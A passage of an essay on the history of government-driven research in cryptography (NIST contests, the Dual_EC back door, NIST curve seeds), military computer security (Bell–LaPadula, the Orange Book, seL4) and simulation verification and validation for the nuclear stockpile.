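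AES also replaced DES as a common target. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack, found with an AI model, on a shortened version of AES. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds and still needs an impractical number of chosen messages, according to The Hacker News (2026).

NIST used the same approach for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers that could break RSA and other widely used public-key systems. The NSA announced in 2015 that it planned to move to quantum-resistant methods. NIST asked for proposals the next year and published the first three finished standards in 2024. In 2022 outside researchers broke two late-stage candidates on ordinary computers, one of them in a weekend on a laptop. NIST is running a further contest for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message,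 and nine candidates reached its third round in May 2026. Two months later Anthropic reported a significant weakness in one of them, HAWK.

In a contest, NIST decides which problem is urgent, and people outside the government do most of the work by proposing solutions and trying to break them. Researchers already knew that quantum computers threatened RSA, but a deadline and the prospect of seeing their algorithms used worldwide gave them a strong reason to work on the problem.

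### Dual_EC and the elliptic-curve seeds

NIST did not choose all its standards through open contests. In the early 1990s it proposed a signature method that the NSA had developed. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that supporters of the rival RSA system claimed the NSA had put a back door in the method. People later had similar suspicions about two NSA contributions based on elliptic curves, which are equations whose solutions, called points, can be added together. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but working out the number from the result is extremely hard.

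The first was Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the messages. Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s. At each step it releases most of the digits of one coordinate of sQ, and it uses a coordinate of sP as the next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

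d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can guess the few missing digits of the output, recover sQ, multiply it by d and predict everything that follows. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but they could not show that anyone had d. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that there was a deliberate back door, and NIST then withdrew the generator. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says outright that the NSA put one there.

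Cryptographers had studied deliberately weakened systems since the 1990s, but the subject became much more active after Dual_EC led them to distrust the NSA. In 2014, Rogaway and two colleagues published a formal treatment of encryption software secretly altered to leak its keys.

The second case was a set of curves that NIST published in 2000 and that now help to secure much of the web. The designers produced part of each curve's equation by running an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where it got them. Some people feared that the agency had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The seeds were rumored to come from English sentences, and Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reported a $12,000 prize for finding them.

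In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds came from the computer's clock. The NSA had used the time to start an ordinary random number generator, then tested its output until it found a suitable curve. The seed for the popular P-256 curve dates from August 16, 1997. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the software engineer who had offered the prize reproduced the result.

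Valsorda also calculated how many options the agency could have had. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2²⁶ seconds. If the agency could have picked any of the first 16 suitable curves at each second, it had about 2³⁰ options, or about a billion. That is too few for a method of planting a weakness described by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, which relied on about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, which remains a small puzzle.

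Most specialists already trusted the curves. But a short note in 2000 explaining how the NSA made the seeds could have prevented years of argument among cryptographers, and as far as anyone can tell, it would have revealed no secrets.

### Did cryptographers neglect mass surveillance?

Snowden's documents also revealed how much ordinary communication the NSA and its partners were collecting. In his 2015 essay, Rogaway called the lack of protection against this collection a failure of his own field. He argued that cryptographers did useful work for commerce, such as securing payment cards, but that most academic research, which he called "crypto-for-crypto", served neither commerce nor privacy.

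Rogaway's best evidence is a comparison of two papers from the early 1980s. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a way to hide who is emailing whom, by sending messages through a chain of computers that each remove a layer of encryption and shuffle the messages. A year later Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a precise mathematical definition of secure encryption. By 2015 the two papers had similar numbers of citations, 4,481 for Chaum's and 3,818 for Goldwasser and Micali's. Rogaway listed the venues of the ten most-cited papers citing each one, and the two lists had no venue in common. Work that followed Goldwasser and Micali appeared mostly at the main cryptography and theory conferences, while work that followed Chaum appeared elsewhere. Rogaway does not think mathematical rigor explains the split, because the main conferences had welcomed other problems before anyone had defined them properly.

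Rogaway also blames military funding for the neglect of Chaum's problem. By his count, the share of CRYPTO papers acknowledging outside American funding that named the Defense Department was below 15% from 2000 to 2010 but reached 65% from 2012 to 2015. However, two researchers had already remarked in 1993 that hardly anyone was working on the problem, so the later surge in defense funding cannot have caused the neglect, though it may have prolonged it. Defense agencies also helped pay for Tor, a well-known tool for browsing anonymously. Rogaway answers that large bureaucracies often pursue conflicting aims.

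The NSA may not have needed to steer anyone. One of its staff attended the 1992 Eurocrypt conference, found no new ciphers and no new attacks on old ones, and wrote in a review, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

Some replies to Rogaway questioned whether cryptographers were the right people to blame. Computational Complexity's *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016) asks whether computer security had failed instead, or whether good research existed but nobody used it, though it leans toward Rogaway's view. A reader replied that there was very little technology to hand over. Carboni's *Cryptography is not a science currently* (2015) objects that cryptographers had understood the moral stakes since the dispute over the DES key. That may be true, but they could have understood the stakes and still worked on other problems.

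Tomescu, a cryptographer writing ten years after the essay, makes a better objection. In 1986 zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, would have looked like crypto-for-crypto. They now protect privacy in some digital currencies, and he thinks those currencies funded much of the recent progress. Rogaway had also been skeptical of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read, but companies including Apple now use forms of homomorphic encryption. Tomescu accepts that money may still go to the wrong places, but he argues that nobody can reliably tell in advance which abstract problems will be useful.

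Kamara, in *Contextualizing Cryptography*, largely agrees with Rogaway but puts more weight on how researchers win respect. In Kamara's account, researchers learn from leading conferences that the best problems are hard, cleanly defined, and stated without reference to the people who might use the answer. If Kamara is right, the field could have drifted away from the problem of surveillance without any pressure from the NSA.

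The main conferences have since become more open to these subjects. CRYPTO in 2017 and Eurocrypt in 2019 included work on the methods that messaging apps such as Signal use to keep changing their keys. *Martin's Blog Post* (2026), by one of the researchers involved, reports that Eurocrypt accepted a paper whose security goals came from ethnography, the close study of how people live and work. But most work on messaging apps protects what people write, while Chaum wanted to hide who was writing to whom.

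## Computer security: the Orange Book and the demand for proved software

The US military was more open about computer security than about cryptography. From the early 1970s it paid companies and universities to work on how to keep information at several levels of secrecy on a single computer, and in 1983 it published a standard that any manufacturer could try to meet.

The security problem arose with time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe universities as relaxed about security. Even in the late 1980s, users of one system at Edinburgh needed only a four-letter password, which could be an ordinary English word. A military computer, however, might hold top-secret files while some of its users had clearance only for secret ones. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA told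 a computer conference that designers must treat every program as hostile and stop it from reading other users' data as well as overwriting it.

That year a defense contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on a computer it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department realized it had no policy for this. It set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. Ware's group reported in 1970, but the department classified the report. A public edition, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, followed in 1979. The group wanted computers to apply the rule for paper documents, so that someone with a secret clearance could read secret files and anything classified lower. It warned that operating systems, the programs that run everything else on a computer, were too large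 to test under all conditions.

Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought that Ware's group had offered few solutions, and he commissioned a second study. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely let people with different clearances share a machine. "Tiger teams", an early form of red team, had broken into every system they attacked, and repairing the flaws they found seemed futile. Even a failed attack would have been weak evidence that a system was secure, since the attackers might have lacked imagination.

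The panel proposed an $8 million research program. It found almost no helpful work under way elsewhere and complained that projects funded by ARPA, as DARPA was then called, pursued whatever interested the lead researcher. The Air Force was openly trying to change what computer scientists worked on.

In the panel's design, one mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use a file or device. It must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough for people to analyze completely. Schell called the software for this mechanism a security kernel. A demonstration version that the nonprofit Mitre Corporation wrote for the Air Force had only about 1,000 instructions.

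### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The kernel needed an exact definition of security to enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of Mitre produced the most influential one between 1972 and 1976, with Air Force money. Write L(s) for the level of a user, or of a program working for that user, and L(o) for the level of a file. In simplified form, the two main rules are:

- No read up: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
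- No write down: s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

Suppose a computer holds a secret war plan and an unclassified lunch menu. Alice has a secret clearance, and her text editor runs at the same level, so it can read both files but change only the plan. Suppose also that an enemy agent has hidden instructions in the editor to copy the plan into the menu, where anyone could read it. An NSA member of Anderson's panel introduced the term "Trojan horse" for such a program. The first rule does not prevent the theft, because Alice is allowed to read the plan. The second rule prevents it, even if nobody inspects the editor, because a program running at the secret level cannot write to an unclassified file.

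### How a proof of security works

These rules are simple enough for mathematical proof. Suppose the kernel keeps a list of which programs have which files open, and whether for reading or writing. The list is secure if every entry obeys both rules. It is empty when the machine starts, and therefore secure. If the kernel adds an entry only after checking both rules, and the levels never change, each step turns one secure list into another, so the list stays secure however long the machine runs and whatever the programs request.

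A real system has too many cases to check by hand, so researchers write the specification in a formal language and use a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the proof and can find some steps itself. They may stop at a design proof, which shows that the design obeys the rules, or go on to a code proof, which shows that the finished program does what the design specifies.

Either kind of proof is only as good as its definition of security. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which answers every request by lowering all users and files to the lowest security level. Anyone can then read the war plan, yet no entry in the list breaks a rule. Specialists disagreed about whether this example refuted Bell and LaPadula's model.

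Real machines also leak information in ways the rules do not cover. Many systems stop people from changing a file while someone else is reading it. The Trojan horse in Alice's editor cannot write to the menu, but it can open the menu for reading. An accomplice's program without clearance can detect when the menu is open, because the system then blocks its attempts to change the file. The Trojan horse can therefore pass on the war plan one bit at a time, opening the menu for a 1 and closing it for a 0. This kind of leak is called a covert channel, and removing all covert channels would badly slow a shared machine for its legitimate users.

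### Who paid for the proofs

Computer scientists had their own reasons to want proofs. By 1968 many thought software was in crisis, and by 1972 proving programs correct was a busy academic subject. The Defense Department enlarged that subject and gave it a specific problem. Government agencies funded a group at SRI International, a Californian research institute, whose members included Robert Boyer, co-creator of an important theorem prover. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) described three years of work at MIT to simplify an operating system so that experts could audit it. The Air Force and ARPA paid part of the cost.

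Lawrence Livermore, one of the national nuclear weapons laboratories, also contributed, though to the study of flaws. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin et al., 1976) reported on a project there that sorted operating system weaknesses into seven classes.

Progress on proofs was slow. SRI's Provably Secure Operating System had a 400-page specification, but after seven years its designers suggested that "potentially secure" might be a better name. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of a kernel and never finished. One successful project verified a network encryption program of just over 4,000 lines. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate, based on that project, that a specialist could verify two to six lines a day. Probably fewer than 200 people had the necessary training.

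Stephen Walker, who led the Defense Department's computer security work from 1978, made verification his main technology investment. He wanted firms to put security into their ordinary products and a government center to grade the results, rather than have the NSA tell cleared contractors exactly what to build, as it usually did. In 1980 he suggested placing the center in the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that had issued DES. Admiral Inman, the NSA director who also wanted to review cryptographers' papers, pounded his desk and said he would never let that happen. Inman then offered to host the center and agreed that it should not work like the rest of the NSA.

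The NSA officer George Jelen remarked that if engineers could prove a system impenetrable, they would gain nothing by keeping it secret.

### The Orange Book

The center opened in 1981 and issued its grading standard two years later. People called the standard the Orange Book after the color of its cover. A revised version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), became official policy.

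Schaefer, the center's former chief scientist, recounts the drafting in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* Mitre proposed letting each manufacturer choose the mix of requirements for grading its product. Schell, by then the center's deputy director, replied that purchasing officers were not security experts and needed a simple scale. The drafters settled on seven classes.

| Class | Name | What it adds |
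|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing, since this class is for products that fail the others |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users log in and control who can use their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | The system records each user's security-related actions |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Secrecy labels and compulsory access rules for a chosen set of users and files |
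| B2 | Structured protection | Rules for the whole system, a formal model of them and a search for covert channels |
| B3 | Security domains | A simpler protected core and a convincing argument that its design fits the model |
| A1 | Verified design | A formal specification and proof about the design |

An A1 system had the same functions as a B3 system, but its makers had to give better evidence that it was secure. They needed a formal model of the security rules, a proof that the model was consistent, and a formal specification of what the protected core did. They had to show that the specification fitted the model, by formal proof wherever the tools allowed, but they could argue informally that the code matched the specification.

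Finally, they had to search for covert channels with formal methods and justify any that remained. As a rough guide, a channel carrying more than 100 bits a second was "high", while one carrying less than 1 bit a second was acceptable in most settings. A page of 2,000 characters would leak in under three minutes at 100 bits a second and in about four and a half hours at 1 bit a second.

The drafters had planned a further class, A2, that would have required proofs about the code, but dropped it because nobody could yet meet it. Boyer and his collaborator J Moore called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued that a customer learns little about the running program from a verified design, especially if one team writes the code and another the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI answered that a manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished proving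 a whole system. He thought proofs were most useful for finding mistakes in the design, since correct code is worthless if the specification is wrong.

Experience supported both of them. At the System Development Corporation, a defense contractor, programmers changed the code without updating the specification, and the proof team ended up deriving its specification from the code. On a later project, Blacker, the company had the proof team check the code as well, and the team found problems early.

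### Why so few systems reached A1

Honeywell's SCOMP became the first A1 system in 1985, but fewer than 30 were sold. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, got its rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

The Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, began planning an A1 kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains that the kernel divided one machine into several virtual computers, so customers could keep their usual operating systems. The developers worked on a machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. A1 required a proof only of the design. Proving the code, at two to six lines a day, would have taken roughly 40 to 110 person-years.

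When outside customers tested the kernel in late 1989, many buyers were moving from shared machines to personal workstations. The kernel also lacked support for Ethernet, the common office network, and export rules would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible and a member of the 1972 Anderson panel, canceled it because he expected too few sales.

The government had created the demand for such systems but was an unreliable customer. Its agencies asked for strong security in their calls for bids and then waived the requirement. One purchasing officer refused to let the Air Force insist on a B2 system, because only one product had that rating and requiring it would have shut out competitors. Evaluators could take months or years to settle what a phrase in the standard meant, and by then a product's hardware might be obsolete. Schaefer could not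 persuade the center's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product on their own approved list.

By the mid-1990s, design proofs were no more common in computer security than they had been a decade earlier. Few firms wanted to keep working on the military's problem once it was clear that the military would not buy enough of the results. Walker complained that the center had wasted the energy of the proof tools' developers by making them convert everything to run on its own aging operating system, and had then restricted who could use the tools. But Boyer and Moore's prover survived and became ACL2, which the chipmaker AMD used to check its processors' arithmetic. MacKenzie and Pottinger saw the lead in formal verification passing to safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, where Europe was stronger.

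### Clark and Wilson's objection

Bell and LaPadula's two rules allow someone with no clearance to overwrite the secret war plan, since this reveals nothing. A bank could hardly let unauthorized people overwrite its accounts. In 1987 Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care most about integrity, meaning that nobody changes data improperly, and that rules based on secrecy levels cannot provide it. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist, had worked on the military-funded project to simplify Multics. David Wilson came from the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney.

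Their alternative came from bookkeeping. In a warehouse, for example, a clerk could change the stock record only through an approved program that also made the matching entry in the accounts. The person who ordered goods could not also confirm their arrival, so fraud would usually take two people. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that someone can also count the stock and compare it with the record. A clearance level is little use here, because the system has to record which programs each person may use on which data.

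The center behind the Orange Book took the objection seriously enough to help sponsor a meeting in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. At a second workshop in 1989, Clark and Wilson described how their model had evolved. *Assessing Federal and Commercial Information Security Needs* (Ferraiolo, Gilbert and Lynch, 1992) then examined what commercial, civil and military users each required.

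The military was not solely responsible for the neglect of integrity. Mitre had modeled integrity in the early 1970s, although it got less attention than secrecy. Schaefer recalls that military and commercial clients were already asking for more varied controls at that time, such as letting a salary administrator change pay but do nothing else. Theorists later showed that no general procedure could decide, for every system with such flexible permissions, whether it was safe. Fixed secrecy levels were much easier to reason about, so they suited researchers who wanted proofs as well as officers who wanted to protect secrets.

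Canada and four European countries wrote their own versions of the Orange Book. Critics abroad objected that it tied strong evidence to elaborate security functions, so a simple device could not get a high grade however thoroughly its makers had proved it correct. The later international standard, the Common Criteria, mostly separates the two. Schaefer considers this a mistake because buyers now face many slightly different sets of requirements that even experts find hard to compare.

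### seL4, HACMS and the cost per line

Formal methods came out of this period with a poor reputation. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* quotes NIST's description of them as too slow and "requiring a PhD in computer science and mathematics".

In 2009 a team at NICTA, a research center partly funded by the Australian government, completed a code proof for a general-purpose kernel, seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C, slightly fewer than SCOMP's kernel had in Pascal. The proof took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, the team verified about two lines per person per day, or about three and a half if the reusable work is excluded, which is close to the estimate from the 1980s. The comparison is rough because kernel code is unusually difficult, but it suggests that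 better tools had made a complete proof possible while the work remained slow.

Engineers can get more from such a proof by using a small verified kernel to keep unverified programs apart. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) tried this with seL4 in unmanned military vehicles, according to Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes a test on Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. A red team had six weeks with the aircraft and more access to its network than real attackers could expect, but could not disrupt its operation. Schell would have said that a failed attack proves little by itself. Here there was also a proof, although flaws in the hardware or in anything else the proof depended on could still have let an attacker in.

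Kathleen Fisher, the founding manager of HACMS, said the result convinced DARPA that it could use the technology in systems it cared about. ARIA, the British agency that funds research on mathematical guarantees for AI, later chose her as its chief executive.

DARPA has since turned to reducing the labor involved. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes a newer program, PROVERS, meant to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers. Booz Allen describes another approach, in which a language model writes a candidate proof and a formal tool checks it. The model's mistakes don't weaken the guarantee, because the tool rejects any invalid proof.

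## Computational science: how the end of nuclear testing made credibility a research subject

The Orange Book's evaluators could try to break into the systems they graded. The people who vouch for American nuclear weapons have had no equivalent test since September 1992, when the US stopped testing after an underground explosion called Divider. Livermore and Los Alamos, which design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, which engineers most of the other parts, still had to assess every year whether the weapons were safe and would work.

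The US had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests since 1945, most of them underground. Designers had used computers since the early 1950s, according to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), but they could get by with fairly simple programs because a test would expose their mistakes. Goodwin and Juzaitis, who ran weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos, admit in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006) that the older models often contained "ad-hoc multipliers", numbers that designers adjusted until the output matched a test. A model tuned this way works best for weapons that closely resemble the tested ones, and is less reliable for a weapon with old plutonium or parts made by a new process.

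### The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative

Victor Reis, who headed the Department of Energy's weapons programs, and Gil Weigand of Sandia led the response, which in 1995 became the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), later renamed Advanced Simulation and Computing. Few people then accepted that simulation and small experiments could replace full tests.

The first goal was faster machines. The laboratories calculated that they needed 100 trillion operations a second, about 10,000 times what they had, to begin moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulations. Intel built the first ASCI machine in 1996 from more than 9,000 off-the-shelf processors. It passed one trillion operations a second three years earlier than expected, and a later machine reached 100 trillion in 2005.

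ASCI also paid for university centers. *DOE Announces Supercomputer Partnerships with Universities* (1997), from AIP's FYI, reports that five universities would share $250 million over ten years, or about $5 million a year each, and get roughly 10% of the time on the department's three most powerful computers. They would do no research on nuclear weapons, according to Caltech, one of the five. Each chose an unclassified problem with similar physics, such as exploding stars at Chicago and accidental fires and explosions at Utah. Reis and Weigand also hoped that the universities would help persuade skeptics that simulation could stand in for testing.

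An astrophysicist at Chicago could join without giving up supernovae. This probably made the program cheaper than one that asked people to change subjects, given what Myers found about medical researchers. The centers' topics are therefore weak evidence of whether ASCI changed anyone's agenda. The methods are better evidence, and at first the emphasis was on detailed models and parallel computers. In the training slides *Overview of Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification, and QMU*, Sandia manager Giunta (2010) dates ASCI's program for checking simulations to about 1999. The university alliance did not formally add such checks to its aims until 2008.

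### Verification and a grid-refinement example

Simulation verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, has two parts. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, often by running it on a problem with a known exact answer. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result when nobody knows the exact answer.

Numerical error arises because a computer cannot calculate something like the flow of air at every point in space. It divides the space into a grid and calculates one set of values for each cell. A finer grid usually gives a better answer but requires more computation, since halving the spacing in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells.

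Suppose engineers simulate the drag on an object three times, halving the grid spacing each time, and get 1.160, 1.040 and 1.010. The results are settling down, and the engineers can work out how fast. The first change is 0.120 and the second is 0.030, so each halving makes the change four times smaller. If the error shrinks in proportion to the spacing raised to some power p, then

2ᵖ = (1.160 − 1.040) / (1.040 − 1.010) = 0.120 / 0.030 = 4, so p = 2

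Numerical analysts call this second-order convergence. It means that the error on the middle grid is four times the error on the finest one. The difference between those two results, 0.030, must therefore be three times the finest grid's error, which makes that error 0.010. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the answer on an infinitely fine grid:

1.010 − 0.030 / (2² − 1) = 1.010 − 0.010 = 1.000

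Engineers can also use the value of p to test the program. If the method is second-order in theory but they find p = 1, the code may contain a bug. The calculation is trustworthy only if the grids are already fine enough for the error to shrink at a steady rate, which is one reason to use three or more grids.

This explains why verification should come before validation, though it doesn't show that the equations describe real air. If a wind tunnel measured a drag of 1.040, the middle grid's result would match exactly, and an engineer who had run only that grid might declare the model a success. But the equations actually predict 1.000, so the grid error would have hidden a 4% error in the physics.

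### Validation and uncertainty quantification

The weapons program took its formal definition of validation from two engineering societies, which define it as the process of finding out how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". The societies accept only experimental measurements as the standard of comparison. The Defense Department also allows expert opinion or the output of another computer program, so a model could in principle be validated without being compared with an experiment.

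Engineers never know a simulation's inputs exactly, so in uncertainty quantification they run it many times with different plausible inputs and study the spread of the results. They distinguish between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, such as small differences between welds, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. More research can reduce only the epistemic kind.

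Giunta describes a Sandia study of an underground building under attack. The team varied nine features of the building and the weapon across 150 simulation runs and identified the three design features that most affected the building's cost and survival. The results influenced the design of an expensive large-scale test. But the team had done little or no formal verification or validation, so it knew how each feature affected the simulated roof but not how well the simulation matched a real roof.

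Giunta also reports that almost every major verification and validation study at Sandia had uncovered at least one serious error in the mathematics or physics. The mildest errors made the code reach the right answer more slowly than it should, while one of the worst kinds made it slowly approach a wrong answer. Giunta managed the program and had an interest in advertising its discoveries, but a manager of simulation work also has reasons not to admit that the simulations were wrong.

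Even so, he calls the subject "a tough sell". Senior officials assumed the programs were already correct and wondered what they had been paying for.

### Quantification of margins and uncertainties

An official who has to approve a weapon needs to know whether the remaining errors matter. In 2001 the three laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, according to a 2009 review by the National Academies. The method extends an old engineering practice of comparing the load a structure can bear with the largest load anyone expects. In a study for the JASON group of scientific advisers, Eardley (2005) explains that the laboratories needed it because the test moratorium ruled out direct experimental checks.

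The method compares how far a part is from failing with how much the engineers don't know. One of Giunta's hypothetical examples concerns voids, tiny holes in a material. With numbers added for illustration, suppose a part fails if a void is wider than 10 micrometers. The expected width is 6, and the largest credible width is 8. The margin M is the distance from the expected value to the limit, and the uncertainty U is the distance from the expected value to the worst credible one:

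M / U = (10 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 4 / 2 = 2

A ratio above 1 means that even the worst credible void is within the limit. Goodwin and Juzaitis want the ratio to be well above 1 for every critical feature of a weapon. If aging raised the expected width to 7 and the worst credible width to 9.5, the ratio would fall to 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, so the part would still pass, but its ratio would be much closer to 1.

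When engineers know only the range of possible widths, they can follow the ratio from year to year, but they cannot convert it into the chance of an oversized void. With many samples, they can instead divide the margin by the standard deviation and estimate the chance of failure.

These ratios also affected which research the laboratories did. A laboratory can raise a low ratio by redesigning the part or by doing research that narrows the uncertainty. Goodwin and Juzaitis describe a decision about a major experiment that depended partly on how much the experiment would reduce the uncertainty at a critical stage of a weapon's operation. They also wanted to use the ratios to decide when a line of research had achieved its purpose and could stop, a decision university researchers rarely have to make.

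The assessment depends on a "watch list" of possible failures drawn up by experts at each laboratory, who cannot calculate a ratio for a failure they have not imagined. Goodwin and Juzaitis called this the most daunting problem and recommended separate red teams with the freedom to question everything and do their own work. The National Academies also found that the laboratories defined some terms differently, and the review committee saw no organized attempt to compare their ways of quantifying uncertainty. Two laboratories could therefore report different ratios for the same part even if they agreed about its condition.

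### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), by Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano at Sandia, proposed a way to describe how thoroughly a team had checked a simulation. Earlier scales had been rather loose. One scale for rating programs began with "It has a name" and then "It has a new name", and another included the level "It works, trust me." The three were also reacting partly to colleagues who thought that more detailed physics, or a sufficiently brilliant scientist, was enough to make a prediction trustworthy.

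Their model has six elements, and each gets a score from 0 to 3.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Little or no detail | Every component as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | Unknown or purely empirical models | Physics-based models that need minimal tuning |
| Code verification | Minimal software testing | Convergence tests for all important algorithms |
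| Solution verification | Numerical errors large or unknown | Small errors on all important results, and independent reruns of important simulations |
| Model validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Measured accuracy for all important results, in conditions directly relevant to the use |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | No analysis of either | Thorough analysis with no significant assumptions |

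At level 0, the team relies on personal judgment. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, and level 2 requires some formal assessment and some peer review. At level 3, independent reviewers examine essentially everything. A low level may be fine for early exploration, while level 3 is meant for decisions that depend mainly on simulation, such as certifying a weapon.

One of the examples in the report has scores of 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the team then ran the simulation several times and found that variation in the strength of welded joints had a large effect, the last score would rise from 0 to 1. The predictions would be no more accurate, but the person using them would have some idea how far off they may be. The scores describe only the work behind a prediction, but Oberkampf and colleagues found that people commonly misread them as measures of accuracy.

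Unlike the Orange Book, Oberkampf and colleagues advised against a single overall grade, though they had learned that senior reviewers would press for a summary. They suggested always giving the lowest, average and highest scores together. In the example, these are 0, about 0.8 and 2. The 0 is probably the most useful because it shows that something has gone unchecked.

Sandia later became even more wary of scoring. *Introduction to Verification, Validation (V&V), Uncertainty Quantification (UQ), and Credibility Processes* (Eckert, 2020) tells trainees that the model is for planning and discussing evidence, and that its results are not an absolute score. The course opens with claims that are not enough evidence on their own, including fifty years of experience, the biggest available computer and a presentation with "a cool video". Sandia has also begun to adapt the model to AI, as Acquesta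 (2024) describes in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*.

### How far the subject spread

Some of the ideas reached the laboratories from outside. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide to verification and validation in 1998, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard in 2006. Both closely followed the Defense Department's definitions, according to Oberkampf and colleagues, and the weapons program then adopted the societies' wording. Engineers who never worked on weapons could use these documents, and in 2018 ASME published another standard, this one for simulations of medical devices.

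NASA wrote an interim standard so that people making critical decisions, such as whether to launch the Space Shuttle, would know how far to trust a simulation. Its staff also commented on drafts of Sandia's maturity model. Some of the debate took place in general scientific magazines. In *Validating the Need to Validate Code*, a reply to readers in Physics Today, Post and Votta (2005) argued that computational science could not inform decisions affecting society unless its credibility improved.

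In 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, published *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models*, a long report on the mathematics of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The Department of Energy helped pay for it, so it is only modest evidence of independent interest. The same is true of the university centers, which the department paid from 2008 to work on these checks. ASME's *Journal of Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification*, which began in 2016, is better evidence, because a journal survives only if enough researchers keep submitting papers.

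The individual tools spread less evenly. Wallstrom writes in the Los Alamos paper *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties* that the method began with nuclear weapons but now has more general uses. At Sandia, the maturity model was still used mainly in simulations for nuclear weapons when Hills, Witkowski and colleagues revised it in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*.

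### Would it have happened without the test halt?

Fluid dynamicists were asking for such checks well before ASCI. In 1986 ASME's *Journal of Fluids Engineering* announced it would reject papers that reported numerical solutions without addressing their accuracy. Patrick Roache, who helped write that policy, published a standard way of reporting grid-refinement results in 1994. Oberkampf's *Methodology for computational fluid dynamics code verification/validation*, a Sandia paper from January 1995, describes checking fluid-dynamics programs as a subject of growing interest. In *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2002), Oberkampf and Trucano also credit researchers in operations research and statistics with developing the terms and methods.

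The work on uncertainty had a different origin. Giunta traces Sandia's methods to studies of nuclear reactor safety and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste. The Environmental Protection Agency set limits on the probability that the store would release radioactive material over 10,000 years. Nobody can run a 10,000-year test, so the engineers had to defend a computer prediction before expert reviewers. Jon Helton, who led this part of the waste project, later became a consultant to Sandia's verification and validation program. A regulator had therefore given engineers much the same problem before the weapons program needed to solve it.

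Grid refinement would very likely have spread without ASCI. The weapons program added money and an obligation to use the methods together. In April 2007 the head of weapons engineering at Sandia directed staff to account for margins and uncertainties throughout a warhead's life. By March 2010 about 800 people had attended Sandia's training events on these subjects. Journal editors can reject a careless paper but can't require a large engineering laboratory to retrain its staff. Without the halt in nuclear testing, research that combined verification, validation and uncertainty would probably have grown more slowly and stayed more scattered among waste storage, reactor safety and fluid dynamics.

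### Can anyone validate a model?

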